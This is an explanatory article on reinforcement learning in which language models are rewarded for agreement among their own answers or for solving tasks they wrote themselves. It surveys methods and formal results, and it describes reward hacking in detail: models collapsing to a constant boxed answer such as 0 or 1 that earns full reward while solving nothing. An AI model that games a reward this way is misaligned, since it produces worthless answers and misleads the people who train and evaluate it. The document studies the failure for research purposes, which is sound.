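# Reward Hacking and Spurious Self-Consistency in Reinforcement Learning from Self-Generated Tasks

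## What does it mean for a model to learn from tasks and rewards it makes itself?

Reinforcement learning from self-generated tasks trains a language model on problems that the model writes itself. The model attempts each problem many times, a rule scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In the most self-contained version, nobody supplies correct answers, and an attempt scores well if its final answer matches those of the model's other attempts at the same problem. Several groups published methods of this kind in 2025, partly because they were concerned that people could not keep writing and checking problems fast enough for training. Early results were strong, but a model's attempts can agree on a wrong answer, and long training that rewards agreement can end in collapse.

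### Policies, rollouts and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on refining language models, introduces the basic terms with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds of trial and error, training shifts the policy towards the actions that brought reward.

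For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a whole response. The policy is the model itself, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. One sampled response is a rollout, and several rollouts for the same prompt form a group. Unlike the thermostat, the model does not start from random behaviour, because it has already learned from a vast amount of text. The reward also differs, in that it usually arrives once, for the complete response, with no separate score for each word.

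A policy-gradient update is the step that turns rewards into learning. The procedure samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that well-scored responses become more probable. In symbols:

∇J = E[ A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here J is the average reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, ∇ is the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average over prompts and sampled responses. A(y) is the advantage, which is the reward for this response minus the policy's average reward on the same prompt. Subtracting that average, called the baseline, leaves the expected update unchanged but makes individual updates much less noisy.

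Someone has to estimate the baseline. An older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network for the purpose, often about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which simply takes the mean reward of the group. If a group's rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

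Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout receives this same advantage. Some variants leave out the division, which *Trust the Critic More* (2026) notes is optional.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408, and four rollouts answer 398, 398, 408 and 398. Checking them against the right answer gives rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and subtracting it leaves −0.25 for each wrong rollout and +0.75 for the right one. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives −0.58 and +1.73. The update makes the response that ended in 408 more likely and the other three less likely. If all four rollouts had earned the same reward, whether 0 or 1, every difference from the mean would have been zero and the group would have contributed nothing to the update.

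GRPO also has two mechanisms that limit how far the policy moves. One removes the incentive for large changes within a single update. The other penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. Lambert observes that many developers of reasoning models now switch this penalty off.

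### Checked answers, and why they run short

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, takes the reward from a mechanical check. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a program compared that answer with the known one. For competition programming, a compiler checked the model's code against prepared test cases. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone improved its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

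A grounded reward comes from a check outside the model, such as running a program or compiling a proof. DeepSeek avoided the main alternative for reasoning tasks, a neural network that learns to predict how good a response is, because its engineers had seen models exploit such networks during large-scale training.

The check takes almost no compute to run. But as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out, every new problem needs its own answer, test or comparable criterion, and these are expensive to produce in expert subjects. Many open-ended tasks have no single right answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that new and specialised domains may lack both labelled data and dependable checkers.

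*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) makes the more ambitious argument that superhuman performance will ultimately require training on problems whose solutions people may not know. Paying people to write answer keys can ease the shortage for ordinary problems, but not for problems whose answers nobody can supply.

### Voting in place of an answer key

The substitute came from majority voting, a technique for using trained models. The model answers the same question many times, and its most common answer becomes the final one. This is usually more accurate than a single attempt. For example, voting raised the DeepSeek model's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. If the majority answer is more likely to be correct than a typical individual answer, a training procedure can use it in place of an answer key.

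Earlier work had done this in one or a few rounds, collecting majority answers and then training the model to imitate the responses that led to them. In the spring of 2025 two groups put the vote inside a reinforcement-learning loop. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called their method test-time reinforcement learning. Shafayat and colleagues called theirs Self-Rewarded Training. The loop is the same in both:

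1. The policy samples a group of rollouts for a prompt that comes without an answer.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout and counts them. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, the answer that training treats as correct.
3. Each rollout whose answer matches the pseudo-label earns a reward of 1. The others earn 0.
4. An ordinary policy-gradient update follows, and the next vote uses the updated policy.

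The reward in step 3 is an agreement reward, which depends on nothing outside the model. In the multiplication example, the vote picks 398, so the four rollouts get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1. The advantages are +0.58 for each wrong response and −1.73 for the right one, the exact reverse of the update that the answer key produced. If three of the four rollouts had said 408, the vote and the answer key would have assigned the same rewards and produced the same update.

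The current policy produces new pseudo-labels at every step. Unlike the labels in one round of imitation, they can get better as the model gets better, but they can also get worse.

Unlike the other group, Zuo and colleagues ran the loop on the benchmark questions themselves, with the answers withheld, which is why the method's name includes "test-time". They sampled 64 rollouts per question for the vote but trained on only 32 of them to save computation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with seven billion parameters, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a gain of about eight correct answers out of thirty. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

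Shafayat and colleagues mostly trained on one collection of problems and tested on others, which is a harder test of whether the model has learned anything general. Each training step used 16 prompts with 32 rollouts each, and every rollout was used both in the vote and as training data. They left rollouts without a readable answer out of the vote, and dropped a prompt if none of its rollouts had one. They used RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. Training with real answers already samples groups of this size, so replacing the answer key with a vote requires no extra computation. Early in training, accuracy rose about as fast as it did with real answers.

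In some versions, the reward is the share of the group that gave the same answer. In the multiplication example, each answer of 398 would receive 0.75 and the single answer of 408 would receive 0.25.

Intrinsic rewards are computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities. The two main kinds reward agreement and confidence. Under a confidence reward, a response scores well if the model assigned high probability to its own words, or if its predictions at each step concentrated on a few candidates. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) groups the methods along these lines and says it is unsettled when training without labels works.

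### A model that writes its own problems

Voting removes the need for an answer key, but someone still has to supply the questions. A separate line of work has the model supply them too. The model acts as both a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which attempts them, and training rewards both roles.

The best-known example is Absolute Zero, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, published in May 2025. A single model plays both roles under different prompts. Its tasks all concern small Python programs, and each one consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Take a program that sorts a list and returns the second element. Given [5, 2, 9], it returns 5. The system builds three types of task from such material:

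- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output, here 5.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and has to find an input that fits. Any list whose second-smallest number is 5 will do.
- In induction, the solver sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it has not seen.

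For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only a program and an input, and the Python executor runs the program to compute the output. Before a task enters the training pool, the executor checks that the program runs without an error and returns something, that it doesn't use certain packages that could damage the system, and that it gives the same output on two separate runs. The third check is needed because a program that depends on chance has no single correct output to predict. Zhao and colleagues limited this check to two runs to save computation, so a program whose output varies only rarely could still pass. A filter of this kind is a data gate, which decides which self-written tasks the model trains on.

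The solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. For deduction, the executor compares the predicted output with the actual one. For abduction, it runs the program on the proposed input and checks the output, so any valid input that produces the target output counts. For induction, it runs the solver's program on the hidden input-output pairs.

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts at a task. The reward is 1 minus the share of successful attempts, except that a task the solver always or never solves earns nothing. If the solver succeeds on two attempts out of eight, the proposer earns 0.75, and on six out of eight, 0.25. The formula gives the highest reward for tasks the solver can only just manage, such as 0.875 for one success in eight, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. Both roles also lose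 points for badly formatted responses.

To keep the tasks varied, the proposer is given a few earlier tasks and instructed to produce something different. The process began with one program that returned its input unchanged. Training on the generated tasks raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score across coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, with no human-written problems in the training data.

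### Three designs that are easy to confuse

Training a model on self-generated tasks involves two separate choices, who writes the tasks and what determines the reward. Descriptions of this research often blur them by calling everything "self-play" or "self-improvement". Yang and colleagues organise their survey around much the same distinction, treating the source of experience and the source of feedback as different axes.

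In Absolute Zero, the model writes its own tasks, and Python provides an outside check by determining the right answers. Test-time reinforcement learning and Self-Rewarded Training use questions written by people, which are at least mostly sensible, but they reward agreement among the model's own answers, using its votes in place of known correct answers.

In the remaining combination, the model writes its own tasks and is rewarded for agreement among its answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case. The system receives one prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems. The proposer writes a question, the solver answers it several times, and each answer that matches the majority receives a reward of 1. The proposer also receives 1 unless the answers all agree, which suggests that the question is too easy, or all differ, which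 suggests that it is too hard. Chen and colleagues considered having the proposer supply the answer too, but decided against it because both roles share the same weights, so there is no reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's. *SeRL* (2025) also uses self-play and rewards majority answers, but it starts from a limited set of existing data.

| Design | Who writes the tasks | What decides the reward | Example |
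|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verifiable rewards | People | Answer key or test cases | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Self-written tasks, outside checks | The model | Running a program | Zhao and colleagues |
| Given tasks, agreement rewards | People | The model's majority answer | Zuo and colleagues; Shafayat and colleagues |
| Self-written tasks, agreement rewards | The model | The model's majority answer | Chen and colleagues; *SeRL* |

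These categories overlap somewhat. For programming problems, Chen and colleagues replace the vote with five unit tests that the proposer writes for each problem, and the solver's reward is the fraction of tests its code passes. Running the code gives an objective result, but the model wrote the tests, so if a test specifies the wrong output, the solver earns reward for producing it.

The reward is also easy to change without changing the rest of the system. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop modelled on Absolute Zero in which the solver can be rewarded either for passing the executor's check or for agreement within a group of 16 rollouts. The data gate can be turned on or off independently, so the experiments can test whether a failure comes from the reward or from the tasks.

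### Terms for what can go wrong

A proxy reward is a measurable reward that developers use in place of their actual goal. Agreement among a model's answers is a proxy for correctness, and it is useful as long as the model's most common answers tend to be right.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without achieving the intended goal, or in a way that undermines it. Researchers have defined the idea formally in several ways. The training update reinforces whatever scored well, so the term doesn't imply that the model wants to cheat.

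A spurious attractor is a state that training moves towards and then stays in, where the rollouts almost all agree but their answers are wrong. Pu and colleagues describe such a state as consistent with the reward but inconsistent with the task. In the multiplication example, training has reached this state when all four rollouts answer 398.

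## How can a model earn full reward for agreement without solving anything?

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. One question asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water for a mole fraction of 0.0348. At training step 846, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams (0.2 moles at 342 grams per mole) but gave its final answer as 0. Another question asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a resistance of k times the speed. The model derived the correct expression, τ₀/k, but again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward of 1.

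Rahman and colleagues took the vote over 16 responses to each question and used the first eight for the update. All the responses ended in 0, so they all matched the majority. The correct working above the final answer had no effect on the reward.

### What an agreement reward measures

The simplest agreement reward to analyse is the share of the group that gave the same answer. Suppose the policy gives answer a to some prompt with probability q(a), and the group has n rollouts. Any one rollout always agrees with itself, which contributes 1/n. It agrees with each of the other n − 1 rollouts with probability Σq(a)², the chance that two independent attempts end in the same answer. The expected reward is therefore

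E[reward] = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) · Σ q(a)²

If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the squared probabilities sum to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. With 16 rollouts, the expected reward is 0.0625 + 0.9375 × 0.52 = 0.55. The formula contains no term for the correct answer, so the expected reward is 0.55 whichever of the two is right.

| Answers to one prompt (n = 16) | Expected reward | Accuracy |
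|---|---|---|
| 60% right, 40% one wrong answer | 0.55 | 60% |
| 40% right, 60% one wrong answer | 0.55 | 40% |
| 50% right, the rest scattered over many wrong answers | about 0.30 | 50% |
| Always right | 1 | 100% |
| Always the same wrong answer | 1 | 0% |

A model that is always right and a model that always gives the same wrong answer both score 1, the maximum. The model in the third row is right half the time but scores less than a third as much as the consistently wrong model, because its wrong answers differ from one another.

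Rahman and colleagues used the all-or-nothing vote, where the average reward for a group is the share of answers that match the most common one. For the 60/40 model, that average is about 0.63. Intermediate values differ from those in the table, but the maximum is the same, and a model again reaches it by giving the same answer every time, whatever that answer is.

### Why wrong agreement is hard to leave

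Many wrong policies earn low rewards and disappear early in training, but unanimous wrong answers persist because equal rewards produce zero advantages. Once all 16 rollouts for a prompt answer 0, that prompt contributes nothing to the update.

Suppose one rollout gives the right answer and the other 15 answer 0. The mean reward is 0.94 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so each wrong rollout gets an advantage of +0.26 and the right one gets −3.87. If rewards came from an answer key instead of the majority vote, the right rollout would get +3.87. Under the vote, the penalty for each correct rollout grows as correct rollouts become rarer.

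Sampling more groups doesn't help much either. If the model still gives the right answer 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one right answer. But the right answer needs nine of the 16 votes to beat a single rival, and the chance of that is about one in a hundred trillion.

Updates from other prompts can still change the model, because they act on the same parameters. If the developers use a KL penalty, it also pulls the policy back towards the reference model, even when every advantage is zero.

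### How fast a majority grows

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* how a majority-vote reward affects the answer that wins the vote. Their training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, so a larger β holds the model closer to the reference. For a fixed reward r, the policy that maximises this objective has a known form, in which each response's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

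With a vote, responses that end in the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β) before rescaling, and the others stay as they were. If p is the total probability of responses that end in the majority answer, a full step takes it to

p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

A full step multiplies the majority answer's odds, p/(1 − p), where p is its share, by e^(1/β), whether the answer is right or wrong. With β = 1, that factor is about 2.72, so the odds of an answer with a share of 0.40 rise from 0.67 to 1.81, which raises its share to about 0.64. A second step raises the share to 0.83 and a third to 0.93.

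Real training makes one gradient update per vote and covers only part of this distance. He and colleagues argue that the new share lies between the old share and the full-step value.

The repeated multiplication also depends on measuring the KL penalty from the current policy, as He and colleagues do, so that the reference moves with the model. If the penalty is always measured from the starting model, a fixed majority's odds can multiply only once in total, and with β = 1 its share would settle at 0.64. A strong enough penalty of this kind stops the majority from taking over, but in practice the penalty is far weaker. Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which makes the multiplying factor e^1000, and the best policy under the objective is then indistinguishable from complete agreement.

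### A theorem about the end point

He and colleagues' Theorem 1 follows the process through many rounds of sampling, voting and updating on one prompt. It has two assumptions:

- Majority stability: the answer that wins the first vote also wins every later vote.
- Effective learning: the probability of the majority answer rises at every update.

The probability of the first majority answer converges to 1, and the remaining gap shrinks geometrically at a rate of e^(−1/β). In the limit, this sharpening produces a policy that assigns zero probability to every response that doesn't end in that answer and keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among those that do.

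As worded, the second assumption is too weak to prove the conclusion. The majority's share could go from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55 and 0.575, with each gain half the last, and keep rising forever without passing 0.60. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the full step. Under that condition, the share does converge to 1. One inequality in the proof is reversed, because progress is slower while the majority is small, but the share still converges to 1 because it never drops below its starting value.

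The rate e^(−1/β) is also a best case, in which each update covers the whole distance. For β = 1, the remaining gap would then shrink by about 63% per update near the end, compared with about 6% if each update covered a tenth of the distance.

The theorem's more important assumption is majority stability, which it does not prove. He and colleagues defend it by noting that, with enough rollouts, the winner of the vote is almost certainly the policy's most probable answer. They argue that this answer remains the most probable because its share keeps rising.

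Both steps can fail. Training usually used eight rollouts per prompt. With a 60/40 split between two answers, the less likely one then wins outright in about 17% of votes and ties in another 23%. An answer can also gain share and still lose the lead, for example by going from 12% to 15% while another goes from 11% to 20%. The full-step formula rules this out because it shrinks all the losing answers by the same factor, but a neural network that is learning from thousands of other prompts doesn't have to follow it.

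He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. They trained on each problem alone for 50 steps, using 1,024 rollouts so that chance had almost no effect on the vote. The majority answers started with shares between 6.6% and 15.1%. All four shares rose at each of the first ten steps and were between 98.5% and 99.8% by step 50, and the majority answer never changed. This is good evidence for the theorem under the conditions that suit it best, with one prompt, a very large group and no other data.

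The same group found a similar result with a confidence reward, which rewards a model for assigning high probability to its own words. They trained a model separately on each of 25 problems. Training did not change whether the model's top answer was correct in 22 cases, but it did in the other three.

Another check by He and colleagues is harder to interpret. They collected eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, fixed the majority labels, and made 1,024 updates on that one batch. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell to zero. They take this as confirmation that training can reach the predicted optimum. It does confirm that a model can earn full reward while getting every benchmark problem wrong. However, a model that had only become more likely to give its most common answers should still solve the benchmark problems where those answers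 were correct. A score of zero suggests much wider damage, some of which could have come from making so many updates on old samples.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CoVo, a method that also uses the reasoning before the final answer, had already presented a similar result. According to its Proposition 1, rewarding the most common response drives the probability of the model's most probable response to 1, which leads to reward hacking if that response is wrong.

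Their analysis assumes a small KL penalty and a training process made of tiny steps without sampling noise. It also replaces the neural network with a tabular policy, which is a table with a separate adjustable number for every possible response to every prompt. If each vote picks the most probable response, majority stability follows from the equations rather than having to be assumed, because that response becomes more probable at every moment while every other response becomes less probable. However, the prompts share no entries in the table, so training on a question about sucrose cannot change the entries for a question about wheels.

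### Two kinds of false agreement

Neither result explains why Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 whatever the problem was, as Rahman and colleagues found. The theorem describes lock-in, in which each prompt keeps its own initial majority answer. If most early attempts at the sucrose question had ended in 68.4, lock-in would have made the model answer 68.4 to that question every time.

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe a feedback loop that locks models into wrong answers, which they call "false-popular mode collapse". A wrong answer wins the vote, training makes it more common, and it wins the next vote by more. On three mathematics benchmarks, they found that the share of majority answers that were wrong rose sharply with difficulty.

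Lock-in ends with the model giving its initial majority answer every time, so its accuracy on the training prompts ends up equal to that of the starting model's majority votes. This is often an improvement, because majority votes tend to be more accurate than single attempts. On hard prompts, however, accuracy can fall sharply. If the right answer has a 30% share on every prompt and one wrong answer has 40%, accuracy drops from 30% to zero.

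A model that gives every problem the same answer is right only on the problems with that answer, however accurate its votes were at the start. After Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 1,200 steps on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems, the model put 1 in the answer box for every prompt. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1, though the correct answer is 8.

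This outcome violates the theorem's stability assumption, since 1 cannot have been the initial majority answer to every problem in the collection. It also conflicts with the predicted final policy, which contains responses only in the proportions the starting model would have produced. A competent mathematics model doesn't normally answer a question about perfect squares with a stray word and a number.

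Shafayat and colleagues explain the result with a simpler argument about the optimum. The objective rewards consistency whether or not the answers are correct, so a policy that gives the same response to every input earns the highest possible reward. Zhang and colleagues raised the same concern in 2025, giving the example of a model that outputs 0 for every math problem. The argument shows that a constant answer is optimal, but it doesn't explain why training ends up there, because lock-in on wrong answers and solving every problem both earn the same reward.

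### Why a constant answer is easy to reach

A model can't easily earn full reward for agreement on a single prompt without solving the problem. If 12 of 16 rollouts answer 68.4 and one answers 0, the 0 gets no reward and training makes it less likely. Training rewards 0 only once it wins the vote. A tabular policy could therefore never drift to a constant answer unless that answer was already the most likely one on every prompt at the start.

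A language model can earn full reward this way because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. On a hard question, the votes may be spread across many answers. Suppose three of 16 rollouts answer 0 and the other 13 all give different answers. Zero becomes the pseudo-label with less than a fifth of the vote. The three matching rollouts each get an advantage of +2.08, compared with +0.26 for each rollout in a majority of 15. Each winning response is therefore reinforced most strongly when the vote carries the least information, even in variants that don't divide by the standard deviation.

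An update that makes 0 more likely on one question can also make it slightly more likely on others. It can then win more thin votes on those questions, and each win reinforces it further. He and colleagues observed this kind of transfer between problems, though in their experiment training on one problem corrected the model's answers to two others. Numbers such as 0 and 1 are natural candidates to spread this way because they are plausible answers to many questions, and so are likely to get a few votes on almost any question.

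The amount of data also seems to matter. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 as well. By the end, the model's samples agreed on nearly every question, but accuracy stayed high, which is consistent with the model locking in an answer to each question rather than giving the same answer to all of them. They conjecture that with so few questions, the model quickly settles on a stable majority answer for each, so the advantages vanish and training stops changing the model before it learns a shortcut.

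With thousands of questions, the model keeps getting new prompts on which its rollouts disagree. Settling on an answer to one question does little to produce agreement on the next, whereas a rule such as "always answer 1" produces agreement on every prompt, even those the model has never seen. Shafayat and colleagues call this an overly simplistic generalisation strategy and suggest that the constant supply of new samples pushes the model towards it.

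They also suspect that harder data speeds up the process, because dropping what the model learned in pretraining becomes easier than solving the problems. In their runs, collapse came sooner on DAPO than on an easier set of 12,000 problems. The thin-vote route would also lead to faster collapse on harder data, since hard questions scatter the votes. If that is the cause, the constant should take over first on the questions with the weakest majorities. The published responses from Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B come from after the takeover, so they can't show whether it happened in that order.

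## How does this failure relate to what is known about reward hacking?

A model that writes 1 in the answer box for every problem earns full reward while solving almost none of them, which fits any ordinary description of reward hacking. But most of the theory assumes that the reward function stays fixed while the policy changes. A majority vote can produce new labels after every update, so each standard result needs to be checked before it is applied here.

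### When a proxy can be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Otherwise, they are unhackable. Two rewards can therefore be hackable even if training would never find such a switch.

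Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. Any increase in the proxy reward then adds at least 1 to the true reward, and neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true reward can't fall.

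This guarantee fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The first policy scores higher than the second on the proxy (1 to 0.5) but lower on the true reward (1 to 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues generalize this point in their Theorem 1. If the policy set contains an open region, which roughly means that all the action probabilities can vary a little in any direction, two rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other must rank every policy identically, unless one of them is constant. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains an open region. But they also prove, in Theorem 2, that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically.

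Theorem 1 requires average reward to be linear, meaning a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Expected agreement is a sum of squared probabilities, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The definition of reward hacking still applies, and one pair of policies is enough to meet it. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has higher expected agreement than one that is right half the time and varies its wrong answers.

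Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and counts it as hacking when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, a model that locks in some wrong answers but becomes more accurate overall isn't reward hacking, while one that answers 1 to everything is. Agreement is hackable in both cases under the stricter definition.

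### True reward that rises and then falls

The classic measurements of reward hacking come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy models to predict its preferences. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

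The gold score rose and then fell. They described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score achieved at a given distance from the starting policy.

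Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the result depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the log of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy (log M) or the allowed KL divergence (K), whichever is smaller. When log M is the smaller, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles it and so raises the achievable gain by at most about 41%. The rule closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to four billion parameters.

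These formulas don't transfer directly to voting. Aouad and colleagues assume the base policy has no information about which responses are good, so all the useful information comes from the comparisons. Voting uses no comparisons, and a language model's votes do contain information about correctness. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy producing responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's scores become unreliable. A vote has no such training data, so the decline under voting has a different cause.

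They also predict that retraining the proxy on new human feedback k times during training would add β·d·log k to the gold score. Majority voting also updates the labels, at every training step, but it takes them from the policy's own answers. If the policy has drifted towards a wrong answer, the new labels move towards it too.

### The geometry of a wrong turn

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains why the true reward can rise before it falls. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space.

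Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, and then along that face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the first stretch increases both. After the path bends, further training may decrease the true reward while still increasing the proxy.

In simulations on grid worlds, trees and randomly generated environments, the true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of experiments. Karwowski and colleagues also derived a stopping rule for developers who know an upper limit θ on the angle. The rule stops training when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its largest possible value. It prevented every drop in their experiments but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

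The geometry fits voting if the labels stay fixed. Suppose a share w of the prompts have wrong labels, and each prompt has n possible answers. The angle between the vote's reward and the true reward then satisfies

cos θ = (1 − w) − w/(n − 1)

With 40% wrong labels and many possible answers, θ is about 53°, and the rule would stop training once the rate of gain fell below 80% of its maximum. To use the rule, developers would need a limit on the share of wrong labels, which they can't get from the votes alone.

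Accuracy can rise and then fall slightly during training, as an example with ten prompts shows. On six easy prompts, the model gives the right answer 85% of the time. On four hard ones, the most common answer is wrong and has a 20% share, the right answer has 15%, and the rest is scattered among other answers. Accuracy starts at 57%. If training multiplies the odds of every majority answer by five, accuracy rises to about 61%, because the gains on the easy prompts outweigh the losses on the hard ones. By the end of training, the model always gives the majority answer, so it gets all the easy prompts right and all the hard ones wrong, and accuracy settles at 60%.

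That fall is tiny compared with a collapse to near zero. For such a collapse to happen on prompts like these, an answer that wins on one prompt has to spread to others and change their labels, which Karwowski and colleagues' fixed-reward account does not include.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to behaviour for which the proxy is reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

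Suppose the base model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. Shifting 1% of the policy's probability to responses that score above 1,000 raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.15. Shifting 0.01% to responses that score above 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0024. The policy behaves as before almost all the time, so its true usefulness barely changes while its average score rises sharply.

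If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the models' scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though they warn that real errors are probably not independent of true value.

Agreement rewards avoid the heavy-tailed problem because they never exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards as a way to prevent it. But the reassuring theorem doesn't apply to agreement rewards, because accuracy has an upper limit and the errors in the reward depend on whether a response is correct. When the majority is wrong, the vote gives too much reward to responses that share its mistake and too little to correct ones.

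The penalty fails here because the base model already makes the mistake often, whereas in the heavy-tailed case it fails because the hack needs so little probability. If a wrong answer makes up 40% of the base model's responses, making it unanimous produces a KL divergence of only 0.92 and increases the average vote reward by 0.6. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, the penalty is less than 0.001.

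### A reward that changes with the policy

Pu and colleagues regard convergence on a false consensus as classical reward hacking with an added feedback loop, in contrast to a single learner exploiting a fixed proxy. The reward changes with the policy even when people write the tasks. When a model both writes and solves the tasks, the proposer's output changes along with the solver's.

*Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) treats ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which the objective is linear in how often each action occurs. Expected agreement is convex. Mixing two answers always scores lower than giving either one every time, so every policy that always gives the same answer is a separate peak. Theory for non-linear objectives has concentrated on concave ones, as *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) points out. Concave objectives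 have no separate peaks where training can get stuck.

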